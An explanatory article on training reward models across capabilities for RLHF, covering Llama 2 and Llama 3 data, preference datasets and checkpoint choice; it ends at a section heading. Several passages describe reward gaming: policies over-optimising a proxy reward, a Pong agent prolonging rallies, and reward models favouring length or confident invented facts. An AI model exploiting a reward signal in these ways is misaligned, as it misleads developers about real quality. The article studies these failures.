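# Reward models that cover several capabilities: how they are trained, combined with fine-tuned checkpoints, and over-optimised

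## What a reward model does in training

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to score responses instead of writing them. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers train it on people's judgements so that, of two responses to the same prompt, the one people would prefer tends to get the higher number. They then use these numbers to improve a second language model, the one users talk to. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some versions do not use reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

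An assistant may be asked to debug a Python script, write a letter in Hindi, or answer a question that requires a web search. Developers treat these as separate capabilities, each with its own data and tests. They can train a reward model for each capability, or train one on comparisons from all of them. Meta mostly did the latter for Llama 3, a family of language models whose weights it released publicly, and its Llama Team described the work in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

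### The four objects involved

The process starts with a pre-trained checkpoint, which is the saved weights of a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model at this stage contains a great deal of information about language and the world, but it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

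In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the checkpoint further on example prompts with good responses, which it learns to imitate. This can work with little data. For this step in training InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the language model that writes the responses and is being improved.

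A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, labelled to show which one a person chose and which one they rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. The question was who the South African president is. One response was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The annotator chose the second response. They may have cared about the correct name, the caution or the fuller answer, but the pair alone doesn't show which.

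The fourth object is the reward model, which developers train on preference pairs. It has the same kind of network as the other models, except that developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number. In Llama 3, the reward model and the fine-tuned model both start from the pre-trained checkpoint.

### Why developers learn the score from comparisons

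The obvious alternative to a reward model is to write the score as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a robot that is supposed to scramble an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what it should contain. With a simple approximation, the robot may score well without scrambling the egg properly.

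Text has the same problem. ROUGE is a hand-written metric that scores a summary by how much of its wording overlaps with a reference summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured how often ROUGE agreed with their human labelers about which summary was better. It agreed about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only with supervised learning, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, on summaries from their better models, trained with human feedback. Their learned reward models still agreed with the labelers 62% of the time on those summaries. ROUGE therefore stopped being informative at about the point where the summaries got good, which is when a developer most needs a signal.

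Another option is SFT, in which the model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people. Developers do use it, but paying people to write good answers is expensive, and Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the best one. People could also grade each response on a scale, but Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent grades. When they tested which approach trains a better model, predicting comparisons worked much better on simulated robot control, but neither approach was consistently better on Atari games.

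Developers use a reward model, rather than asking people about every response, mainly to save money. Training can involve far more responses than anyone could pay people to read, so developers collect a limited set of comparisons and use the reward model to score the remaining responses. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

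The learned score can only be as good as the judgements behind it. The labelers Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on their labels predicted the choices of labelers in the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers outside it with 69.6%. The models therefore generalised decently to new labelers, but one company had screened and instructed all the labelers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

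For this reason, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the reward model as a proxy objective. Researchers call the score that developers optimise the "proxy reward". It stands in for a better measure of quality, which they call the "gold reward".

### From two scores to a probability

The link between scores and preferences is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the assumption is that

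P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. It turns any difference, however large, into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts about a 73% chance that a person would pick A over B. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates one player's chance of beating the other.

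Lambert derives the formula from a simpler one, in which each response has a positive strength p and the chance that A wins is A's share of the total, p_A / (p_A + p_B). A network can output any number, but strengths must be positive, so Lambert writes p as e^r. The scores above give strengths of about 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) is again about 0.73.

Some consequences matter a good deal later on:

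- Only differences count. Scores of 102 and 101 give exactly the same prediction as 2 and 1, so a single score means nothing in isolation. Developers often fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.
- Scores for different prompts need not share a scale. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that one can add any amount that depends only on the prompt and leave every predicted preference unchanged. For a reward model that covers several capabilities, this means that the comparisons do not settle whether a 4 on a coding prompt is better than a 3 on a chat prompt.
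- One number per response implies a ranking. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce that.
- The formula treats a large gap as near certainty, but people slip up even on easy comparisons. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

### Ways to use the scores

The simplest method is best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. If developers then use the selected responses as SFT examples, the method is called rejection sampling. Usage varies, though, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats the two names as synonyms.

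Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), changes the policy by alternating between two steps. First, the policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. Then the algorithm makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowering the probability of the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any probability more than a set fraction (such as 20%) from its value when the batch was generated.

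KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the SFT model it started as. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero if the two models are identical, and its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural.

During PPO, developers subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues write that this penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and keeps its responses close to the kind that the reward model saw in training. The scores become unreliable for responses far from that kind, and a policy can keep gaining proxy reward while the gold reward falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

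Researchers also use KL divergence to measure how hard someone has optimised against a score, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still does. For best-of-N, the formula log N − (N − 1)/N gives about 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 2.4 for N = 30, but it can greatly overstate the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains an example in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N gets.

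Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does. Putting that score into the Bradley–Terry formula gives an ordinary classification problem, and solving it raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

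### Where the method came from

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained a reward model and a policy side by side on simulated robots and Atari games, while people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a ready reward formula. Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts, at a larger scale than earlier work on text and with PPO as the optimiser. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only with supervision. Some of the gain came from longer summaries. Ouyang and colleagues widened the range of tasks to what OpenAI's customers were asking for, including stories,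 brainstorming, question answering and rewriting. Their labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT's reward model thus covered many kinds of request, but over 96% of the prompts were in English and code was rare. By the time of Llama 3, code, reasoning, tool use and other languages had become separate targets.

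### The order of work in Llama 3

The Llama Team calls the reward model and the language model the backbone of its method. The work runs as follows:

1. Train a reward model "covering different capabilities" on top of the pre-trained checkpoint, with preference data from human annotators.
2. For each of the annotators' prompts, sample responses (typically 10 to 30) from one of the best models so far, and keep the one that the reward model scores highest.
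3. Fine-tune the pre-trained checkpoint on those winners, together with synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated data.
4. Train the result further with DPO, mainly on the most recent preference pairs.
5. Average the weights of models from runs with different data or settings, which the team did for the reward model as well as for the SFT and DPO models.
6. Collect new preference pairs and new fine-tuning data with the latest models, and go round again, for six rounds in total.

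Ouyang and colleagues used PPO to train InstructGPT's policy directly towards higher scores. In Llama 3, by contrast, the reward model mostly filters the training data, and the policy learns by imitating the responses that pass. The Llama Team also tried PPO, but reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests.

Llama 3's repeated rounds have a precedent in the work on Atari. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what they wanted. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that the reward model should get fresh comparisons of the policy's current behaviour, and each new round of Llama 3 supplies some.

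This recipe dates from 2024, and the field has changed since then. Liu and colleagues list feedback from AI models in place of human annotators, and rewards that a program can verify, among the newer extensions. Llama 3 is still a good case because it is unusually well documented. Meta published the share of comparisons from each capability, the number of responses sampled per prompt and the changes to the training objective since Llama 2.

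## Collecting human comparisons across capabilities

Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on the choices of annotators, who talked with Meta's models and picked the better of two replies at each turn. Most of these conversations were in English and did not target a particular capability. Coding, reasoning, tool use and other languages together supplied less than a fifth of the comparisons, so it is unclear how well one reward model can judge replies in these areas.

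### How Llama 3's annotators made a comparison

In the process described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, an annotator writes a message and two different models answer it. The annotator picks the better answer and rates it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. The conversation continues, and the annotator compares two more answers at the next turn. Conversations average 3.8 turns. The team later splits each conversation into one example per turn, with the earlier turns included in the prompt.

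After choosing, annotators can also improve the winning answer, either by rewriting it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it revise the answer. The prompt then has three ranked responses, with the edited one at the top and the rejected one at the bottom. This helps when both original answers are weak, because the edit adds an example that is better than either.

The team then trains the reward model only on pairs that annotators marked "significantly better" or "better", and discards the rest. Suppose two answers to a coding question both work, but one has slightly clearer variable names. An annotator would probably mark it "slightly better", so the team would discard the pair.

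Between rounds, the team reviews the annotations and gives the annotators feedback. It also makes the prompts harder as Llama 3 improves and targets areas where the model still lags.

### Why two different models write the answers

Two samples from one model often share the same mistakes, so the annotator has little basis for choosing between them. The Llama Team therefore deploys several models it has trained on different data and with different recipes. Its stated reasons are that the models have different strengths and that the resulting data is more varied.

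The clearest example is the code expert, which the team branched off from the main pre-training run and trained on another trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. The team then fine-tuned it much like the main model, but mostly on code, and used it to collect human annotations for code in later rounds and to write some of the fine-tuning data. The team also built a multilingual expert, whose extra training used 90% multilingual text, and collected annotations in other languages with it until the main pre-training run finished.

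The likely benefit is that annotators see good answers to hard questions. If neither program works, the annotator can only choose the one that fails less badly, and the reward model gets no example of a correct solution to that problem. The drawback is that the two models' answers may also differ in length and formatting, and a reward model can learn to favour one model's style instead of better answers.

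### How much of the data each capability gets

The Llama Team published these figures for the comparisons it used in training:

| Capability | Share of comparisons | Average turns | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 4.1 | 271.2 |
| Coding | 6.93% | 3.2 | 462.9 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 1.6 | 129.9 |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 1.8 | 420.9 |

General English includes knowledge questions and precise instruction following, along with whatever else falls outside the other three groups.

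The table shows how the team divided its data, but not the number of comparisons or how accurately the reward model scores code. We can therefore only infer how a 5 to 7% share affects a capability's scores.

Training counts each comparison once, however long the responses are, so general English has about 12 times as much influence as coding and 16 times as much as the multilingual data. This could be a problem if the capabilities have conflicting standards. For example, people may like a full explanation in chat, while the right response before a web search is one short query. If the reward model can't determine from the prompt which standard applies, it will probably use the chat standard.

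A small share of a large dataset can still be a lot of data. If Llama 3 had only as many comparisons as Meta collected for Llama 2, about 1.4 million, then 5.19% would be roughly 74,000. Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a capability, and reasoning and tools make up 21.19% of the fine-tuning examples, compared with 5.89% of the comparisons.

### How Llama 2 divided its comparisons

A year earlier, Meta had sorted its comparisons by helpfulness and safety instead of by capability. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons that Meta collected itself. The basic task was almost the same. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and rated the strength of their preference on four levels, the lowest being "negligibly better / unsure". The team chose comparisons over other kinds of feedback mainly to collect the widest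 range of prompts.

Helpfulness and safety had separate guidelines because they can point in opposite directions. Detailed instructions for making a bomb may be helpful to the person who asked, but they are unsafe. For safety, the guidelines told annotators to focus on adversarial prompts, meaning ones that try to draw out a bad response. Annotators also recorded whether each response was safe, which sorted the pairs into three bins:

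- In 18% of pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other was not.
- In 47%, both responses were safe.
- In 35%, both were unsafe.

The team excluded any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also find the safer response better. In fewer than one in five of the remaining pairs, the annotator preferred a safe response to an unsafe one. When both responses are unsafe, the label shows only which one the annotator preferred. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns only the difference between the two scores, so such a pair doesn't train it to lower both.

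Touvron and colleagues collected annotations in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, they gathered comparisons using the latest version of Llama 2-Chat, the fine-tuned model, so that the reward model stayed accurate as Llama 2-Chat's responses changed.

They also used about 1.5 million comparisons from seven public datasets, more than a million of them from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The team first used this data to start training the reward models while annotation was under way. They later kept it because it did no visible harm and might make it harder for the policy to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

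Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tried many data mixtures for each. The final safety model was trained on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. Touvron and colleagues found that the 10% especially improved accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe. This is some evidence that a small share of the data can matter, at least when it helps with cases that the rest covers poorly.

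### How far annotators agree

Annotators agree more often when one response is clearly better, and reward models are more accurate there too. Touvron and colleagues tested their reward models on comparisons they had held out of training:

| Strength of preference | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
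| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the reward models learned very little about the closest pairs. This may explain why Llama 3's developers dropped the two lowest levels. But dropping them has a drawback, because in rejection sampling the reward model chooses among responses from a single model, many of which will be close in quality.

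Under the Bradley–Terry model, random disagreement shrinks the gaps between scores. Suppose that careful annotators would prefer A to B 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.9. If annotators accidentally record the wrong answer 20% of the time, A wins only 77% of the labels (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2), and the best-fitting gap is about 1.2. A still scores higher, but it takes more comparisons to be sure of the order. Systematic disagreement does more damage. If hurried annotators lean towards the longer answer, the labels will be biased towards length, and collecting more of them won't help.

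In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA describe a 2024 dataset for which annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They measured agreement between annotators with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. For helpfulness, kappa started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, kept only the three closest of up to five ratings, and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. It rose to 0.791 when they then dropped samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points.

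By then, about half of all the annotations had been discarded. Some of the improvement in agreement came from clearer instructions, but some came automatically from removing ratings that disagreed. A high final kappa shows that the labels are consistent, but a new annotator might still give different ones.

The same caution applies to NVIDIA's next dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering. Agreement was slightly lower for the multilingual subset (0.857) than for the code subset (0.897). The multilingual annotators' overall preferences also cluster around a tie, while those for code, science and general prompts cluster around a clear preference for one side. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because a different company supplied the multilingual annotators, or because the multilingual prompts were easier.

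Discarding near-ties, as Meta did for Llama 3, removes a larger share of a capability's data if its annotators hedge more, even if the responses differ just as much in quality.

### Who makes the labels now

Few annotators can judge all of Python, organic chemistry and Korean. HelpSteer2's annotators were fluent in English but had no expertise in code, so NVIDIA filtered out prompts that were in other languages or contained code. For HelpSteer3-Preference, it hired specialists. Annotators for science and mathematics needed a relevant degree, those for code needed software engineering work experience, and those for the multilingual subset had to be fluent in the language. They could search the internet but couldn't use language models.

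Other developers have looked for cheaper labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from 40 million public preference pairs and used people and language models to clean them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, hired no annotators for their main dataset. They took pairs of answers from Stack Exchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one.

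| Dataset | Size | Source of the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 pairs of rated responses | About 1,000 annotators in the US, at least three per response | 92.0% on RewardBench with a 340-billion-parameter model, the top score in June 2024 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, three to five per pair | 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, from two different reward models |
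| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 40 million pairs, of which 26 million passed the checks | Existing public labels, checked by people, language models and reward models | Average of 85.8% on seven tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 73.8% for the best earlier open model |
| WorldPM | About 15 million pairs | Votes by Stack Exchange users | Steady gains at spotting flawed answers, but none on matters of taste |

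RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench are all tests of whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

In experiments on an early version of the Skywork data, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs and got a reward model no better than the one they started with. When they checked the pairs first, the scores kept rising as they added more.

Their checking has two stages. In the first, which covers fewer than a million pairs, people verify a small set of labels, and the team tests the current reward model on that set. For each pair the model gets wrong, the team retrieves up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. For each pair it gets right, the team retrieves fewer as the model's confidence rises, with four at 60% and one at 90%. Language models then label the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team repeats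 this process eight times. In the second stage, which has no human review, the team chooses which of the remaining pairs to keep based on agreement between reward models and language models.

Liu and colleagues tried the ingredients separately on one round of the first stage. Language models on their own improved the average test score by only 0.1 points, while checking by people gave 2.3 points over the starting model. Giving the language models human-labelled examples was worth 0.9 points. How the people worked also mattered a lot:

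- Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points.
- With notes on what a good response to that prompt should contain, the gain was 1.1 points.
- With search engines, language models and detailed rules as well, it was 3.2 points.

So a simple choice between two responses, without help, may add little once a reward model is decent. The result for language models on their own is less certain to last, because the team could not afford to use the newest reasoning models for labelling at scale, and today's models are considerably stronger than the ones it had in early 2025.

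Votes have a different weakness. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the Stack Exchange pairs and sorted their tests into three kinds:

- **Adversarial tests** pair a good response with one that reads well but contains an error or misses the question. Models of every size got steadily better at these with more data.
- **Objective tests** have a checkable answer, as in mathematics or code. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on a few, and the largest improved on all six.
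- **Subjective tests** ask which response people, or another language model, happened to prefer. More data did not help at any size, and sometimes made the results worse.

Wang and colleagues think style partly explains the failure on subjective tests. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those where the shorter one had. More training data closed this gap and made the model rely less on length, but its scores then fell on tests whose judges prefer long answers. After correcting for style, the largest model scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but scores still did not improve with more training data, for reasons the team leaves open. Forum votes therefore look like a good source for judging correctness but a poor substitute for asking users what kind of answer they like.

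### Whether a capability needs its own comparisons

Code makes up 21.9% of HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual prompts 19.9%, and science and mathematics 12.2%, each a much larger share than in Llama 3's preference data. NVIDIA trained reward models on different combinations of the subsets, so comparing them shows what a capability's own data contributes.

The code subset contributed surprisingly little to performance on code. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained only on that subset scored 65.5% on the code part of RM-Bench, while one trained on everything except code scored 68.4%. The gap was wider on the coding part of JudgeBench, at 54.8% against 71.4%. But the published scores there move in steps of about 2.4 points, which implies only around 42 pairs, so the two models differed by seven correct answers.

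The likely explanation is that NVIDIA asked its code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests measure only correctness. A company that wants readable code might be happy with what the reward model learned. This suggests that the size of Llama 3's 6.93% share may matter less than what Meta told its annotators to look for.

The reward model trained on all the subsets scored below a more specialised model on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. It scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, against 82.4% for the model trained on multilingual data alone, and 68.9% on JudgeBench, against 73.7% for the model trained on the three English subsets. Length affected the two specialised models differently. When the wrong answer was as concise as the right one, both picked the right one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model fell to 59.8%, but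 the multilingual model only to 78.3%. The subsets apparently taught different preferences, so training on both would produce a compromise between them.

The English model improved a policy far more than the multilingual one when NVIDIA used each for training, so the multilingual model was not simply better. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which another language model judges the answers, the English model raised the policy's score from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it to 69.8.

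There is also evidence that preferences carry over from one subject to another. In the WorldPM project, Wang and colleagues trained one model on 800,000 pairs from across Stack Exchange and another only on pairs from its mathematics board. On a test of ordinary chat preferences, the first scored 62.8% and the second 62.9%. HelpSteer2's reward models also did well on the reasoning part of RewardBench, although their training data did not emphasise reasoning. This is weaker evidence, because the right and wrong answers in some of RewardBench's mathematics pairs are formatted differently, and a reward model could use the formatting to tell them apart.

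This kind of transfer helps most where a capability has few comparisons of its own. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, and it scored 60.8% on the code part of RM-Bench. Training it on the Stack Exchange votes first raised the score to 69.3%. When they used a set of about 800,000 comparisons instead, the votes added little, raising the score from 72.2% to 73.5%.

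## Turning a pre-trained checkpoint into a reward model

A reward model learns from these comparisons by reducing a number called the loss. Lambert computes this loss in three lines of code in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook. It is harder to choose a checkpoint to start from and to work out what the scores mean.

### The new output layer

A language model processes text from left to right. At each token it computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarises the text so far. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this list has 8,192 entries. The final layer uses 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, to convert the list into one score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

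A reward model needs one score instead of 32,000, so its final layer has only 8,192 weights, one for each entry. The score is the weighted sum

r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, φ is the hidden state and η is the list of weights. Developers usually read the score at the last token of the response, because only that hidden state reflects the whole response.

If developers froze the rest of the network and trained only this layer, the problem would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' hidden states, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain. If the hidden states of working programs differed systematically from those of broken ones, the regression could find weights that separate them. In practice, developers train the whole network, so the hidden states also change to carry more information about what people prefer.

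You can't tell from a single score which part of a response was good. If a coding answer contains a working program and a wrong explanation, both affect the same score. Some reward models give more detail. An outcome reward model estimates at every token whether the response will end in a correct answer, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. The Llama Team trained both kinds, in addition to its general reward model, to filter out flawed solutions to reasoning problems.

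### Which checkpoint to start from

Developers can start a reward model from a checkpoint at any stage of a language model's training. The Llama Team used the pre-trained checkpoint. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues had started from chat model checkpoints so that the reward model would contain the same information as the chat model.

Touvron and colleagues were worried about invented facts. Suppose the chat model has learned the date of an obscure treaty and the reward model has not. The reward model then can't distinguish the right date from a made-up one, and it may score whichever answer sounds more confident higher. Training on those scores would encourage the chat model to make things up. The argument is plausible, but they offer it as a rationale, not as an experimental result. It also may not count much against Llama 3's choice, because most of a model's factual knowledge comes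 from pre-training, and a reward model that starts from the policy's own pre-trained checkpoint should have most of the same knowledge.

Traditionally, developers have started from an SFT model. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, compared several stages directly, using versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Three of these come from Tülu 3, an open project that published its checkpoints after SFT, after DPO, and after a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers trained each version on the same small set of comparisons, related to HelpSteer2, and tested it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories:

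| Starting point | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained checkpoint | 93.9% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 79.1% | 72.9% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 95.3% | 70.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | 94.7% | 69.1% | 82.3% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| Tülu 3, final model | 93.3% | 65.6% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 80.2% |
| Meta's own Instruct model | 95.3% | 68.2% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 83.2% |

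SFT raised the overall score by more than 11 points, with nearly all of the gain in Chat Hard, safety and reasoning. The reward model trained from the pre-trained checkpoint was barely better than guessing on Chat Hard. The stages after SFT lowered scores somewhat, most of all in reasoning, which is odd because the last Tülu 3 stage was meant to improve mathematics. Ahrabian and colleagues note that 69% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs are about code, which might explain the drop, but they leave the question open.

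Meta started from a pre-trained checkpoint, the worst starting point in these results, but the comparison used very little preference data, which probably matters a lot. A reward model that starts from a pre-trained checkpoint has to learn from the preference pairs alone what a good refusal looks like, or that a chat answer should follow the instructions. A few thousand pairs may not be enough for this. Meta had far more, and trained larger models. Nobody has published the same comparison at that scale. The drop after SFT is also less certain than the gain from SFT, because the evidence for the drop comes mainly from one family of models.

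Another option is to train on cheap comparisons before the expensive ones. The WorldPM project did this with Stack Exchange votes, which helped a lot when few human comparisons followed and very little when there were hundreds of thousands. The choice of starting checkpoint may also matter less as the number of human comparisons grows.

In December 2024, half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench used a Llama 3 model as their base. Ahrabian and colleagues also tested whether that was a good default by turning 40 chat models, with between 494 million and 10.3 billion parameters, into reward models. They used the same training data for every model but tuned the learning rate for each one. Within each size group, the best model beat the Llama 3 model by 3% to 14%. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families consistently outperformed Llama 3.

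Training 40 reward models took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so it would be useful to use published benchmark results to predict which base model will make the best one. Many ordinary benchmarks correlate strongly with reward-model accuracy (0.8 or more), but each is poor at identifying the best candidates. A regression did better with five inputs: two coding tests, a toxic-language test, an instruction-following test, and the number of parameters. This suggests that a base model's skill at a capability helps it judge that capability, though RewardBench's heavy use of code may explain why two of the inputs are coding tests. Whether the reward model and the policy should share a base depends on how developers use the scores.

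### What the reward model keeps from pre-training

Two base models with similar accuracy can still lead to reward models that favour different answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

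In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based reward model had given its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. To check whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues used a list of words that psychologists sort into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern ties to other people (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Half of the 54 versions of the question were positive, like the one above, and half were negative, asking for example about the worst thing ever. On the positive versions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative versions, as expected if the scores reflect a real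 leaning. The difference was medium-sized, with averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

Both the Llama-based and Gemma-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

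The researchers found the same pattern in the language models that the reward models were built on. Both the instruction-tuned and the pre-trained versions of Llama gave agency words relatively high probabilities, compared with Gemma. The researchers also calculated the reward that would turn one model into the other. As in DPO, this reward is proportional, up to a constant for each prompt, to the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response. Very rare tokens can produce huge ratios that make no practical difference, so the researchers weighted each token by its average probability under the two models. In the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, "Freedom" ranked first out of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and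 Llama 3 models they tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

To test whether more preference data would remove this effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases, with identical settings and varying amounts of data. They describe the effect as "surprisingly durable". A likely reason is that preference pairs seldom involve freedom or love. Pairs about Python or travel plans provide very little training signal on either, so the network would mostly keep the leanings it started with.

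One-word answers are an unusual test. Ordinary responses differ in many other ways that affect the score, so it is hard to say how much of this leaning would carry over to a policy that writes full paragraphs. But the same reasoning applies to any question that the comparisons barely cover, and in Llama 3's data that could include many questions people ask in languages other than English.

### The ranking loss

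For each pair, the reward model's loss is

−log σ(r_c − r_r),

where r_c is the score of the chosen response and r_r the score of the rejected one. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the annotator's actual choice. Minimising the average loss therefore makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. Other gaps give:

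| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted chance of the actual choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −0.8 | 31% | 1.17 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

Training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, both in proportion to one minus the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred. This factor is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 0.8 higher, and only 0.05 when it scores 3 higher. Pairs the model gets wrong therefore influence training much more than pairs it already orders correctly with confidence. This is useful when the label is right, but if an annotator clicked on the wrong response and the model confidently prefers the other one, the factor is close to 1 and the update moves the scores in the wrong direction.

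### Llama 2's margin

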